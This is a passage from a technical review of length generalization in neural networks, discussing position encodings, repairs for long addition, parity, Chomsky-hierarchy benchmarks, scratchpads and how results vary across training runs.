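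Choosing the best run also hides how much the runs differ. Liu and colleagues' best four-layer transformer for parity scored 100% on sequences of the training length, while the median of the 20 runs was 80.9%.

A few runs can easily miss a rare solution. If a share $p$ of networks holds it, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs finds it is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For the two-stage sorting networks with $p = 0.26$, there is a 22% chance that five runs would all miss the solution. Among decimal Neural GPUs, 5.5% handled long carries, so there is a 57% chance that ten runs would all fail to do so, and 53 runs would be needed for a 95% chance of at least one success. If 20 runs all fail, the true share of successful networks could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

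A useful report gives the number of runs, the share that solved the task inside the training range, and the full spread of scores outside it. Runs that never learned the task provide no evidence about extrapolation, so the report should count them separately. Gatmiry and colleagues excluded such runs when they calculated how vector length affected the share of two-stage networks. The report should also include what varied between runs. The initial weights varied in the sorting study, while only the order of the training data varied in some of Li and colleagues' comparisons.

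If a single trained network extrapolates, the architecture can represent a solution that works on those inputs and training can find it. If it fails, a different seed might have succeeded, so the failure is weak evidence about the architecture. Researchers can also study one network in detail to learn how that particular set of weights works, as in the finding that four language models use a bag of heuristics for short sums. That finding doesn't show whether a copy trained from a different seed would use the same heuristics.

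## Failures caused by how positions are represented

When a network fails on longer inputs, retraining it with a different random seed sometimes fixes the problem. Other failures occur with nearly every seed because they come from the network's design. In transformers, the position encoding is one cause of such failures.

### Why learned positions break on longer inputs

Suppose that a transformer trains on sums of two $n$-digit numbers, with $n$ at most 20 and digits written units first. Each digit is one token, and the answer always has $n+1$ digits, padded with a zero if necessary. The first number fills positions 1 to $n$, the plus sign is at position $n+1$, and the second number fills positions $n+2$ to $2n+1$. The equals sign is at position $2n+2$, and the answer fills positions $2n+3$ to $3n+3$. The longest training sequence is therefore 63 tokens plus an end marker.

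With learned absolute positions, the network adds a vector $p_i$ from a table of positions to the vector $e_i$ of the token at position $i$:

$$x_i = e_i + p_i$$

Training adjusts $p_i$ only if some training sequence has a token at position $i$. Otherwise $p_i$ doesn't affect any output during training, so its gradient is zero. After training, $p_{64}$ and all later vectors are still essentially random.

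Now the network receives two 30-digit numbers to add. The question fits within the first 62 positions, but the answer runs from position 63 to 93. From position 64 onwards, the network computes its queries, keys and values from vectors that are partly random, so a query that should match the two digits of the current column can match any other token instead. Even if the rest of the network could add perfectly, it would get the answer right only by chance.

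The trained vectors can also cause errors when a position's role changes. For example, position 45 always holds an answer digit in training but holds a digit of the second number in a 30-digit sum.

*Rational Transductors* (2026) trained a standard transformer with learned positions on sums of 10 to 40 digits, and its accuracy dropped to 0% immediately beyond that range. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of carrying over long distances. But the position table had 5,000 entries, and ordinary training on sums of up to 40 digits would never update most of them, so untrained position vectors alone could explain the failure.

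### Encodings that continue past the training length

The original transformer used sinusoidal encodings, which compute each position's vector from sine and cosine waves of different lengths. The formula gives a vector for any position, but the network may still not be able to use it. For example, a sine wave that repeats every 1,000 positions rises from 0 to about 0.39 over the first 63 positions and reaches 0.55 at position 93. A network trained only on those first 63 positions never received a value that high from this wave.

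Relative encodings represent the distance between two tokens instead of their absolute positions. Many of them add a bias $b$ to the score that compares the query at position $i$ with the key at an earlier position $j$:

$$\text{score}(i,j) = q_i \cdot k_j + b(i-j)$$

The language model T5 uses a table of learned biases. All distances above a threshold share one entry, so the network always has a trained value for long distances but can't distinguish between them. ALiBi (attention with linear biases) uses $b = -r(i-j)$, a penalty that grows linearly with the distance $i-j$. If $r$ is 1/4, the penalty is 5 for a token 20 places back and 10 for a token 40 places back. If their match scores are equal, the nearer token gets about 150 times as much weight.

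Rotary encoding, which many current language models use, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. For one pair of coordinates and a rotation speed $\theta$,

$$(R_{i\theta}\,q)\cdot(R_{j\theta}\,k) = q\cdot R_{(j-i)\theta}\,k$$

where $R$ is a rotation by the angle in its subscript. The score depends only on the distance between the tokens, but distances that were absent from training produce new combinations of angles.

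A transformer can also work without position encoding if each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, because the number of tokens it can attend to then gives its position. For example, if a head averages over all available tokens, and the start marker contributes 1 and every other token 0, the result at position $t$ is $1/t$. This works at any length in principle, but neighbouring positions become harder to tell apart as $t$ grows. The results at positions 10 and 11 differ by about 0.009, and those at positions 100 and 101 by about 0.0001.

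In *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that relative encodings suit addition because the same rule applies in every column. However, the distance between matching digits depends on the length of the numbers. In the format above, the network has to attend to the digits $n$ and $2n+1$ places back, which is 20 and 41 places for 20-digit numbers but 30 and 61 for 30-digit numbers.

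Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, studied this problem for one attention head that uses only positions. They fit the head at the training length and measured the share of new positions at which it still attended most to the right token. A rotary head scores 1 when the right token is always the previous one, and 0 on a copying task, where the distance to the right token grows with the sequence. They prove that a relative encoding keeps working beyond the training length only if the required distance settles on a single value for nearly all later positions and the encoding can favour that distance. ALiBi cannot favour the previous token by position alone, because a linear penalty always puts the highest score at one end of the sequence.

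Han and colleagues note that their theorem does not cover addition and sorting, because the right token in those tasks depends on content as well as position. Content can also help a network extrapolate. In their experiments, networks extrapolated on a task that requires finding an earlier copy of a token, even though the position-only score was 0.

### Comparing the encodings

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, compared sinusoidal encoding, T5's relative position biases, ALiBi, rotary encoding and no encoding. They trained transformers with about 107 million weights from scratch on ten tasks, using three seeds for each task and encoding. Eight tasks had training inputs of lengths up to 20 and test inputs of lengths up to 40. These were copying, reversing, addition, sorting, parity, adding a list of numbers,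 evaluating polynomials and following chains of variable assignments. The other two, SCAN and PCFG, are existing datasets with their own splits between short and long inputs.

In most tasks, every encoding gave perfect or nearly perfect accuracy at the training lengths. On longer inputs, the networks with no positional encoding had the best average rank, with T5's biases close behind. ALiBi came in the middle, and sinusoidal and rotary encodings did poorly. The networks with no encoding had attention patterns most similar to those of the T5 networks, which suggests that the networks with no encoding had learned to track distances between tokens.

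An average rank shows which encoding did best, but not how far any of them extrapolated. Zhou and colleagues (2024) report that extrapolation on addition in this study reached only 1.125 times the training length. In their own tests on longer sums, leaving out positional encoding was not the best choice.

The ranking also depends on the task. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* compared nine encodings at three network sizes, training on inputs of size 8 to 32 and testing up to 256. Sinusoidal encodings extrapolated when the task was to look up an item by its index, and relative encodings when it was to find what had followed an earlier copy of a token. On brackets with unlimited nesting depth, only networks without a positional encoding extrapolated, and only for one of five seeds at one size. None of the nine encodings extrapolated to 256 digits on binary addition. A failure with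 one encoding is weak evidence about the architecture, because another encoding may succeed.

Longer inputs contain both new positions and new distances. *Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) separates the two by keeping every sequence at 256 tokens and changing only the distance over which the network has to copy ten tokens. In training, that distance was between 15 and 25 tokens. Networks with rotary encoding, ALiBi and no encoding all did well in that range. Outside it, the networks with no encoding did best and the rotary networks did worst, although their test sequences contained no positions or angles that were absent from training. Untrained vectors therefore can't explain this failure. The networks probably had difficulty relating tokens that were farther apart or closer together than in training.

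Nevermann and Gros report the best of five runs, although the runs differed little. They also found that small networks struggled to learn the copying task even at the training delays, and that small networks without a positional encoding did worse than those with one.

### Repairs for addition

One fix is to train on every position number that the test will use. With randomized positions, a five-token training sequence might have positions 3, 17, 40, 88 and 131 instead of 1 to 5. The numbers stay in order but come from a range larger than any test needs. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) reports that a newer version of this method does better on copying than no position encoding.

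In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to add numbers of 1 to 30 digits, using ordinary consecutive positions that started at a random number, which trained all the position vectors. The networks still extrapolated poorly, and overall no better than networks with no position encoding.

Index hints are letters that mark matching digits. With hints, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues introduced them in 2023 as part of a format designed around RASP-L programs, and their networks extrapolated to 1.5 times the training length. When the network writes the digit after an "a", it can find the digits to add by looking next to the earlier "a"s. It can therefore match letters instead of finding positions, but the hints double the length of both the question and the answer.

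Zhou and colleagues combined index hints with reversed numbers, randomized positions and FIRE, a relative encoding with the bias

$$b(i,j) = f\!\left(\frac{\psi(i-j)}{\psi(\max\{L,i\})}\right), \qquad \psi(x) = \log(cx+1)$$

where $f$ is a small trained network and $c$ and $L$ are trained numbers. The fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so $f$ never receives an input outside that interval, however long the sequence is.

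This combination produced the best-of-ten score of over 98% on 100-digit sums. Without hints, all the encodings failed on longer sums, and two of them did poorly even on 40-digit sums. Extrapolation also increased disproportionately with the length of the training numbers. Models trained on up to 10 digits did not extrapolate, but those trained on up to 20 digits extrapolated to 25, those trained on 30 to 45, and those trained on 40 to 100.

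Zhou and colleagues combined three sets of initial weights with five orderings of the training data and found that both affected accuracy on long sums. Accuracy on long sums also fluctuated during training, while accuracy at the training lengths stayed near perfect. Excluding two runs that failed almost completely, over 90% of the wrong answers to 100-digit sums had only one wrong digit. The errors were spread fairly evenly across the number and were about as common with a carry as without one. This looks more like occasional slips than a rule that stops working at a certain length.

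Abacus embeddings give every digit a learned vector for its place within its own number, counting from the units, so digits in the same place share a vector. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, trained networks on numbers of up to 20 digits. In each batch, the count started at a random number from 1 to 100, so that training covered the vectors for later places. Over three runs, the networks averaged 92.9% accuracy on sums with 21 to 100 digits, and 99.1% when they also added a copy of the input at every layer and reused layers in a loop. The method worked on numbers of up to 120 digits. The table of vectors is still finite, so the largest place covered in training sets a limit.

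Cho and colleagues developed a similar idea, position coupling, at about the same time. It gives all the digits in a column the same position number. For 653 + 049, the digits of each number could be numbered 6, 7 and 8. The reversed answer 2070 then gets 8, 7, 6 and 5, so its first digit has the same position number as the 3 and the 9 that determine it.

With coupled positions, one-layer networks trained on numbers of up to 10 digits reached 70 digits, those trained on up to 20 reached 135, and those trained on up to 30 reached 200. Cho and colleagues counted a length as reached if the median exact-match accuracy across their runs exceeded 95%. Networks trained on up to 160 digits reached 500. Cho and colleagues also proved that a one-layer transformer with coupled positions can add numbers whose length grows exponentially with the dimension of its vectors.

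For each run, they chose the version of the network with the lowest error on a separate set of 200-digit sums. The network didn't train on these sums, but the choice favours versions that happen to extrapolate at that point in training. Since Zhou and colleagues found large fluctuations during training, choosing a version using only short sums might have given lower scores.

*Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* extended the method to sums of more than two numbers. Cho, Cha and colleagues had the network write the running total after each number in a scratchpad. One set of position numbers marked each digit's place, and another marked which number in the list the digit belonged to. Networks trained on at most 10 numbers of up to 10 digits reached a median exact match of at least 90% on up to 30 numbers of up to 30 digits. Networks with no position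 encoding or with FIRE failed completely on 13 numbers of 13 digits, even with the scratchpad. A version for multiplication trained on numbers of up to 10 digits and reached a median of at least 78.55% on products of 20-digit and 15-digit numbers.

| Method | Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers in the test | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints, randomized positions and FIRE | 40 digits | 100 digits | Over 98%, best of 10 runs |
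| Abacus embeddings with looped layers | 20 digits | 100 digits | 99.1%, mean of 3 runs |
| Position coupling | 30 digits | 200 digits | Over 95%, median of 8 runs |
| Position coupling | 160 digits | 500 digits | Over 95%, median |
| Two-level coupling with a scratchpad | 10 numbers of 10 digits | 30 numbers of 30 digits | At least 90%, median |

Position coupling seems to have the best result to date among repairs based on positions, at 500 digits. Its extension from 10 digits to 70 is the best by ratio of test to training length. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) describes such methods as extrapolating to two to three times the training length with high but imperfect exact match, but that range is too low for position coupling. The Rational Transductor, a different design that combines a transformer with a learned finite-state machine, trained on 10 to 40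 digits and added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly.

### Stopping at the right length

A network also has to mark the end of its answer, usually with an end-of-sequence token. In the 20-digit example above, this token never comes later than position 64 in training, so a network could learn to always stop by that position. On a 30-digit sum, it would then stop after the first answer digit.

Zhou and colleagues found that networks with position encodings other than FIRE systematically failed to find the start or end of the addition and stopped too early. In a related failure, the Neural Turing Machine wrote its end marker after every copy beyond the eleventh.

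The scoring method determines whether ending an answer in the wrong place counts as an error. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) counts a sum as correct only if the end marker is also in the right place, so a network that writes 59 correct digits of a 60-digit answer and then stops gets no credit. Nevermann and Gros score each token with teacher forcing, so their results show whether a network can find the right token but not whether it can stop.

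Researchers can test whether stopping is the only problem by blocking the end marker and checking the digits that follow. If those digits are correct, the network had a working method for producing digits but a poor rule for stopping. Padding and place labels can make stopping easier. In Cho and colleagues' format, the answer always has one more digit than the padded numbers, and the position numbers show which column the network has reached.

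### Does a repair show that the rule was already there?

The repairs support the view that many transformers fail on long sums because of their position encoding. Position coupling changes the position numbers but not the architecture or the sums, and it extends accurate addition from 30 digits to 200. Zhou and colleagues conclude that nothing inherent in the design of transformers prevents extrapolation on addition.

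Repairing how positions are represented shows what a transformer can learn when the positions are easier to use. It doesn't show that the unrepaired network had already learned to add, because each repair requires training a new network with different weights. Joulin and Mikolov's stack networks provided stronger evidence that a failing network had already learned the algorithm, because rounding their operations cured the failure without changing the weights.

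A more basic objection is that matching the digits is part of the algorithm. Someone who adds 653 and 49 on paper has to write the 9 under the 3. Zhou and colleagues divide addition into finding the right digits and adding them with the carry. They consider the first task the main obstacle to extrapolation, since the second has only a finite set of cases. The networks they examined, which had trained on 10 digits and failed on 11, often used digits next to the correct ones. McLeish and colleagues likewise suggest that representing each digit's place is harder for a transformer than the addition itself.

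On this view, position coupling and Abacus embeddings supply the part that the network couldn't extend to longer numbers. *Neural Isomorphic Fields* (2026) shows how much this part matters. A transformer trained on numbers of up to 12 digits solved 92.5% of 12-digit problems but none with longer numbers. When the network received the digits of the current column directly, it solved 89.0% of 20-digit problems with simple one-digit codes and 92.5% with a more elaborate number representation. Each figure is from one run with 200 problems per length. Reed and de Freitas's LSTM showed a similar effect when it received both digits of each column together.

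Other methods leave more of the digit matching to the network. With index hints, the network has to write the letters in the answer itself and use them to find the matching digits. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) doesn't label the digits. It trains a network on short reversed sums and a longer related task, such as adding each column without carrying. The best networks often added correctly up to the length of the related task, while networks trained only on sums failed past the training length. Practice on long sums without carries seems to have taught the network to match distant digits, which it could then combine with the carrying rule it had learned on short sums.

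The objection seems right to me about what the evidence supports, so the claim about a repaired network should include what the designer supplied.

A network with position coupling receives digits labeled by place and applies a column rule to numbers far longer than those in training. This is less than learning to add two strings of digits without those labels. The tests also used random sums, which rarely contain long carry chains. Writing the units digit first, however, makes the exact carry rule easier to learn.

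### Four failures between two and three digits

*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) examines how position errors combine with other errors in a very small transformer. The training set contained all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, in the format 49+07=056. These sums include all 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, so a network that followed the column procedure would have seen every case it needs to add three-digit numbers.

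The first failure concerned the layout of the sums. Networks with learned absolute positions got 92.0% of the two-digit sums right, but only 0.08% when Shintani wrote the same sums with extra zeros, as in 049+007=0056. Adding the longer layout to the training data raised accuracy on that layout to 44.3%, but accuracy on the original layout fell to 58.9%.

Simplified versions of position coupling and Abacus embeddings scored 0.00% and 0.02% on the new layout. This doesn't contradict the results on longer sums. Shintani's networks were much smaller and trained on numbers of a single length, so they had little chance to learn how the layout changes with length.

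The networks next failed on the hundreds digit. In the training sums, this digit of the answer is 1 if the tens column produces a carry and 0 otherwise, and the networks seem to have learned to use it as a carry flag. For 241 + 320, such a rule gives 0 in the hundreds column instead of 5. At this step, the networks gave the flag digit a higher score than the correct digit. Training on examples aimed at this error reversed this ranking, but training on the same amount of extra ordinary data did not.

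Even after this repair, networks often wrote the correct upper digits followed by the wrong lower ones. Shintani calls this a failure of recombination. Examples that paired the lower digits with the correct upper digits helped more than examples that trained either part alone. Among the remaining errors with correct upper digits, 95% to 97% affected only the tens digit. The network tended to make that digit too small when the tens column produced no carry and too large when it did.

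The table compares exact-match scores on three-digit sums for networks that received extra control data and networks that received examples aimed at each error. The carry-flag networks had one layer and the others had two.

| Error and training data | No carry into the hundreds | Carry into the hundreds | Carry into the thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry flag, control | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Carry flag, targeted examples | 3.3% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
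| Recombination, control | 41.8% | 49.6% | 45.8% |
| Recombination, targeted examples | 73.3% | 75.3% | 71.6% |
| Tens digit, control | 70.6% | 74.9% | 66.4% |
| Tens digit, targeted examples | 79.7% | 85.5% | 82.2% |

The layout failure depends on how the network represents positions, while the carry flag is a heuristic that is right on every training sum and wrong on most three-digit sums. A single score of 0% on three-digit sums would not distinguish these two failures. The later scores also measure less extrapolation than the first scores, because each repair adds training examples that target the error.

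Shintani also built a baseline that stores the column cases from the training data in a table and uses them to reconstruct new sums. When trained on a random 80% of the two-digit sums, it got all the others right. On a split that held out sustained carrying, it scored zero. It followed the school procedure in both tests, but in the second its table lacked the cases it needed. With all 10,000 sums, the table would be complete, and the baseline could add three-digit numbers correctly once someone had lined up the columns.

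## Failures caused by limits on what the architecture can compute

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s. The order of the bits doesn't matter, so a transformer doesn't need position encodings to solve it. Delétang and colleagues trained transformers on parity with strings of up to 40 symbols, using one of four position encodings or none. The best network scored 52% on longer strings, where guessing scores 50%. Because the transformers failed even without position encodings, bad position vectors can't fully explain the failure. The architecture may instead have too little memory or do too little computation for long inputs.

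### Four tasks and the memory they need

A procedure that works on inputs of every length needs some way to remember what it has read. Parity needs very little memory, since a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, can compute it with two. Liu and colleagues' transformers learned to simulate finite automata.

A finite automaton cannot recognize strings with equal numbers of a's and b's at every length. Suppose an automaton with ten states reads a run of a's. There are eleven runs with 0 to 10 a's, so at least two of them, say three a's and seven a's, must leave it in the same state. If three b's follow, the automaton gives the same answer to aaabbb and aaaaaaabbb, although only aaabbb has equal numbers. Adding states can increase the length at which mistakes begin but cannot eliminate them. A counter that goes up by 1 for each a and down by 1 for each b works at every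 length because the count can grow with the input.

To reverse a string, for example to turn abb into bba, a machine has to remember the order of the letters as well as their number. A stack is enough, since the machine can push each letter and then pop them in reverse order. To copy abb, the machine has to start its output with the letter it read first, which is at the bottom of the stack. It can do this with a tape, a row of cells that it can move along, read and overwrite.

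These machines correspond to levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which Noam Chomsky proposed in 1956 to classify languages by the rules that generate them. Finite automata recognize regular languages, machines with a stack recognize context-free languages, and machines with a tape as long as the input recognize context-sensitive languages. Machines with counters don't fit neatly into one level, because some counting tasks are context-sensitive.

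A network can therefore fit every training length and still be unable to represent the general algorithm. For example, if the training strings have at most 40 letters, an automaton with 81 states can track the difference between the numbers of a's and b's in all of them, but it would be wrong on some longer strings.

A network with a finite state cannot reverse strings of every length, but this limit doesn't show where a real network will start to fail. The recurrent networks in Delétang and colleagues' study had a state of 256 numbers of 32 bits each. These 8,192 bits are in principle enough to store any string in their tests, so the finite state doesn't explain a failure just beyond 40 letters. A network more likely fails that early because training never required it to store more than 40.

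### Fifteen tasks and 20,910 networks

Delétang and colleagues tested whether the Chomsky hierarchy predicts which networks extrapolate. They trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks, of which four need only a finite automaton, four need a stack, and seven are context-sensitive. The main comparison covered a simple recurrent network, an LSTM, a recurrent network with a stack (Joulin and Mikolov's design), a recurrent network with a tape, and a five-layer transformer. Each network had to turn an input string into an output string rather than judge whether a string belongs to a language, because there is no general way to construct a sufficient set of incorrect strings for training.

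Training strings had lengths from 1 to 40 and test strings had lengths from 41 to 500. If $A_\ell$ is the share of output symbols a network gets right at length $\ell$, its score is the average over the test lengths:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{460}\sum_{\ell=41}^{500} A_\ell$$

The researchers counted a task as solved if the score reached 90%, a looser standard than exact match. They reported the best score over ten seeds and several other settings. The table shows the percentage scores for five of the tasks. Guessing gives 50%, or 20% for sorting.

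| Task | Simple recurrent | LSTM | With stack | With tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (finite automaton) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 |
| Reversing a string (stack) | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 62.3 |
| Writing a string twice (tape) | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 52.8 |
| Binary addition (tape) | 50.3 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 100.0 | 54.3 |
| Sorting five kinds of symbol (counters) | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |
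| Tasks solved, out of 15 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 2 |

The recurrent networks mostly follow the hierarchy. The simple recurrent network solved only the four regular tasks. Adding a stack let it also solve three of the four stack tasks, and adding a tape instead let it solve those three plus four of the seven context-sensitive tasks. No network solved binary multiplication or square roots. Unlike the Neural GPU, these networks do too little computation per symbol to multiply long numbers.

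The scores of 61% to 62% on reversal are consistent with no extrapolation beyond the training length. A network that got the first 40 symbols of every answer right and guessed the rest would score about 61%, averaged over lengths 41 to 500.

The level of a task also depends on how the input is presented. Binary addition needs a tape here only because the two numbers come one after the other. If the two bits of each column came together, two states would be enough, and Reed and de Freitas's LSTM extrapolated to about 2,000 digits in that format. The LSTM's score of 55.5% here shows that it has difficulty lining up two numbers, not that it can't learn to carry.

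The tape network also had a built-in action that jumps along the tape by exactly the length of the input, which is the jump needed to return to the start of a string before copying it. It could take extra steps before it had to write anything. Its success on copying shows that training can find a procedure built from these operations, but the network didn't have to learn how to return to the start of the string.

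Delétang and colleagues also looked inside some of the networks that succeeded. A stack network trained on reversal pushed every symbol until the input ended and then popped until the stack was empty. On parity, the same kind of network never pushed anything. The states of a simple recurrent network trained on parity formed four clusters, one for each combination of the result so far and the last symbol. Two states would have been enough, but the network seems to have also tracked the parity of the other symbol. These observations support claims about the steps the networks took that scores alone could not.

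More data did not help the transformers. Networks with 5 to 25 layers were trained for 100,000, 1 million and 10 million steps, and all fifteen combinations scored between 49.9% and 52.0% on parity and between 50.8% and 55.9% on binary addition. The extra data still came from lengths 1 to 40, so the result does not cover training on longer sequences. Some of the deepest networks also scored at chance on comparing the first and last symbols, a task that smaller networks had solved, so they may have had trouble training at all.

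A wider training range did help the stack networks. They failed to extrapolate on reversal when trained on strings shorter than about 10 symbols and succeeded when trained on longer ones. Delétang and colleagues suggest that the networks learn something like a lookup table when the training range is very short.

### What the best run shows

The best score across seeds shows whether training can find weights that work, and the average shows how often it does. The tape network averaged 74.3% on binary addition, with a best score of 100%. The transformer averaged 35.7% on sorting, with a best score of 91.9%, so the claim that transformers solve sorting rests on an unusually good run.

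Taking the maximum score across runs also favours architectures with more runs. For each task, the simple recurrent network had 30 runs (ten seeds at three learning rates), the transformer had 150 and the tape network had 180. If 2% of runs extrapolate, the chance of at least one success is 45% in 30 runs and 97% in 180. The researchers also chose the best run by its score on the test lengths.

For failures, the best result across runs is more convincing evidence. If all 150 transformer runs fail at parity, and we treat them as samples from one process, the true success rate is probably below 2%. But each combination of position encoding and learning rate had only ten runs, and a combination that succeeds a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of failing in all ten.

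### Where transformers depart from the hierarchy

Transformers failed on three of the four easiest tasks but solved a sorting task at a much higher level. This makes sense if attention averages over the whole input at once and largely ignores order. To sort a string made of five kinds of symbol, a network only has to count each kind. The easy task they did solve only requires comparing the first and last symbols.

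Changing how the network writes its output changed some of these results. In the main experiment, the transformer received empty slots for the answer and filled them all in one pass. Delétang and colleagues also trained transformers that write one symbol at a time, as language models do. These scored 100% on writing a string twice, up from 52.8%, but only 40.4% on sorting, down from 91.9%. The researchers suggest that copying became easier because the symbol to copy stays at a constant distance throughout the answer, and that sorting became harder because each position could attend only to earlier ones. The low copying score in the main experiment therefore doesn't show that transformers in general can't copy.

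### Parity in a fixed number of layers

An attention head that weights every bit equally returns their average, which is $m/n$ for a string of $n$ bits with $m$ ones. The strings 01 and 0011 both have an average of 1/2, but 01 has an odd number of 1s and 0011 has an even number. The network can't compute parity from the average alone, so it also needs $n$.

Suppose that attention averages the bits of an $n$-bit string, giving $m/n$, where $m$ is the number of 1s. To compute parity (whether $m$ is odd or even), the small network after the attention has to flip its answer between 0 and 1 every time $m$ goes up by 1. This takes 40 flips spaced 0.025 apart for 40-bit strings, and 500 flips spaced 0.002 apart for 500-bit strings. If the network has one hidden layer of $w$ rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, its output as a function of $m/n$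 consists of at most $w+1$ straight segments. Each segment can cross the decision threshold only once, so a network of fixed width can make at most $w+1$ flips, however long the string is.

Limited precision sets another bound. In the 16-bit format that many networks use, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 1/2048 apart. On strings of more than 2,048 bits, some consecutive counts round to the same value, and no later layer can separate them.

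Delétang and colleagues found this kind of blurring in a trained transformer. Its task was to track a position on a ring of five places through a series of steps, which can be done by counting each type of step. The network instead computed each type's share of the steps. On strings of 20 symbols, its internal vectors formed five clear clusters, one for each final place, but the clusters moved together and mixed as the strings grew longer. The network scored 61.9%, against 20% for guessing, so it had learned a sensible method that was too imprecise for long strings.

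More layers could in principle avoid the need for exact counting. With the pairwise shortcut that Liu and colleagues described, a network would need nine layers to handle 500 bits, and a five-layer network could handle only 32. But the networks with 10 to 25 layers did no better on parity, so depth can't have been the only obstacle.

The theory of circuits gives a more precise account of fixed depth. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, summarise earlier proofs that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and no scratchpad can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and moderate size can solve if they include threshold gates, which check whether enough of their inputs are 1. Parity is in this class. If $t_k$ is 1 when the string has at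 least $k$ ones and 0 otherwise, then

$$t_1 - t_2 + t_3 - t_4 + \dots$$

is 1 for an odd number of ones and 0 for an even number. For 1101, this gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1. The circuit stays shallow at every length, but it needs one threshold gate per bit, and the theory allows a different circuit for each length. A single transformer has to use the same weights for all of them. Parity's place in TC⁰ therefore doesn't guarantee that one trained network can do it at every length.

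Most researchers believe that tracking an object through a series of arbitrary shuffles of five places is a problem outside TC⁰, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it at every length in a single pass, however it is trained.

### Writing out the steps

A scratchpad gives the network another forward pass for every token it writes, so the amount of computation grows with the length of the scratchpad. In principle this removes the limit, since a transformer with an unlimited scratchpad can simulate any computer program. Whether training finds a method that extrapolates still depends heavily on what the network writes in the scratchpad.

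In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer transformers on parity with strings of up to 30 bits and tested them on strings of up to 60. Networks with a naive scratchpad failed on the longer strings, but those with a different scratchpad remained accurate at twice the training length. For 1101, this second scratchpad reads "even, odd, even, odd". The network alternates between the two words, starting with "even", until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. The last word is the answer.

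This format works because the network never has to find a particular bit. At each step it only compares the number of words written with the number of 1s, which one threshold can do. If it instead wrote the running parity after each bit, it would have to find the next unread bit every time, at a distance that changes with the input length. Kraus and colleagues identify this retrieval by position as one of two main barriers to extrapolation, along with copying arbitrary strings.

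They also prove a limit on scratchpads, assuming a fixed vocabulary, standard position encodings and an idealised learner that picks the simplest transformer that fits all examples up to some length. The proof uses C-RASP, a small programming language similar to RASP-L. Scratchpads written by C-RASP programs can only decide problems in TC⁰, the same class as without a scratchpad. Under these assumptions, scratchpads for problems outside TC⁰ will fail at some longer lengths, even though a scratchpad that would solve them exists. The theorem concerns the idealised learner, so it does not directly apply to ordinary training.

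The limit disappears if the vocabulary can grow with the problem. Kraus and colleagues give every cell of a simulated tape its own label, called a signpost, which works like an index hint. They also have the network record each change as an old and a new value, so that it can work out a cell's current value by counting, without finding the latest entry. For example, if a cell starts at 0 and changes to 1, back to 0, and to 1 again, the records show two changes to 1 and one change from 1, so the cell must now hold 1. With signposts and these records, a transformer can simulate any program, and the scratchpad grows only in proportion to the program's running time.

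With signposts alone, models answered accurately on shuffles of five objects up to about 1.7 times the training length. Adding the change records improved the results. Each result comes from the top three of several runs, chosen using a validation set that included longer inputs.

### When training on short chains is enough

Huang and colleagues proved, for a simplified case, how far a scratchpad learned by ordinary gradient-based training can extrapolate. Their transformer has one layer and no position encoding. The input lists a chain of steps, each of which applies an action to one variable to produce the next, and the network writes out the value of each variable in turn. For every value, attention has to find the next action and the current value in the text, and the rest of the network then applies the action.

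One task works like a dial: each action turns it by a fixed number of places, and exactly one action leads from any place to any other. By the theorem, training on chains of one and two steps is enough for much longer chains, up to length $d^{c}$, where $d$ is the vocabulary size and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The other task uses arbitrary shuffles, and the theorem guarantees extrapolation only up to a constant multiple of the training length.

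The experimental results are consistent with this. Networks trained on chains of five steps were almost perfect at 160 steps on a dial with six positions, but generalized only modestly beyond five steps on shuffles of five items.

The difference is how sharply attention picks out the relevant items. Before the last answer, a 5-step chain has 10 items, 8 of them irrelevant, and a 160-step chain has 318 irrelevant items. If each irrelevant item gets 1/1000 as much weight as the two relevant ones together, the irrelevant items get under 1% of the total weight at 5 steps and 24% at 160. If each gets 1/50 as much, they get 14% at 5 steps, which might do no harm, but 86% at 160. Both networks would give correct answers throughout the training range.

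Huang and colleagues argue that shuffles produce less sharp attention because the wrong shuffle can still give the right next place. This happens for 24 of the 120 possible shuffles, or one in five, so training does less to correct a network that attends to the wrong item. This can't be the whole explanation for their experiment, though, because a random action on a dial with six places is also right one time in six. Another difference in their analysis is that on shuffles the trained network relies much more on the action than on the current value, which makes it harder to keep attention balanced between the two.

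The researchers then extended the range by self-training. A network trained on chains of 5 steps labelled chains of 10 steps, trained on its own labels, and repeated this at 20 and 40 steps. The final network was almost perfect on shuffles up to 160 steps. This does not contradict the limit that Kraus and colleagues proved, because every variable in the chain has its own name, so the vocabulary has to grow with the chain.

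### Repeating the same layers

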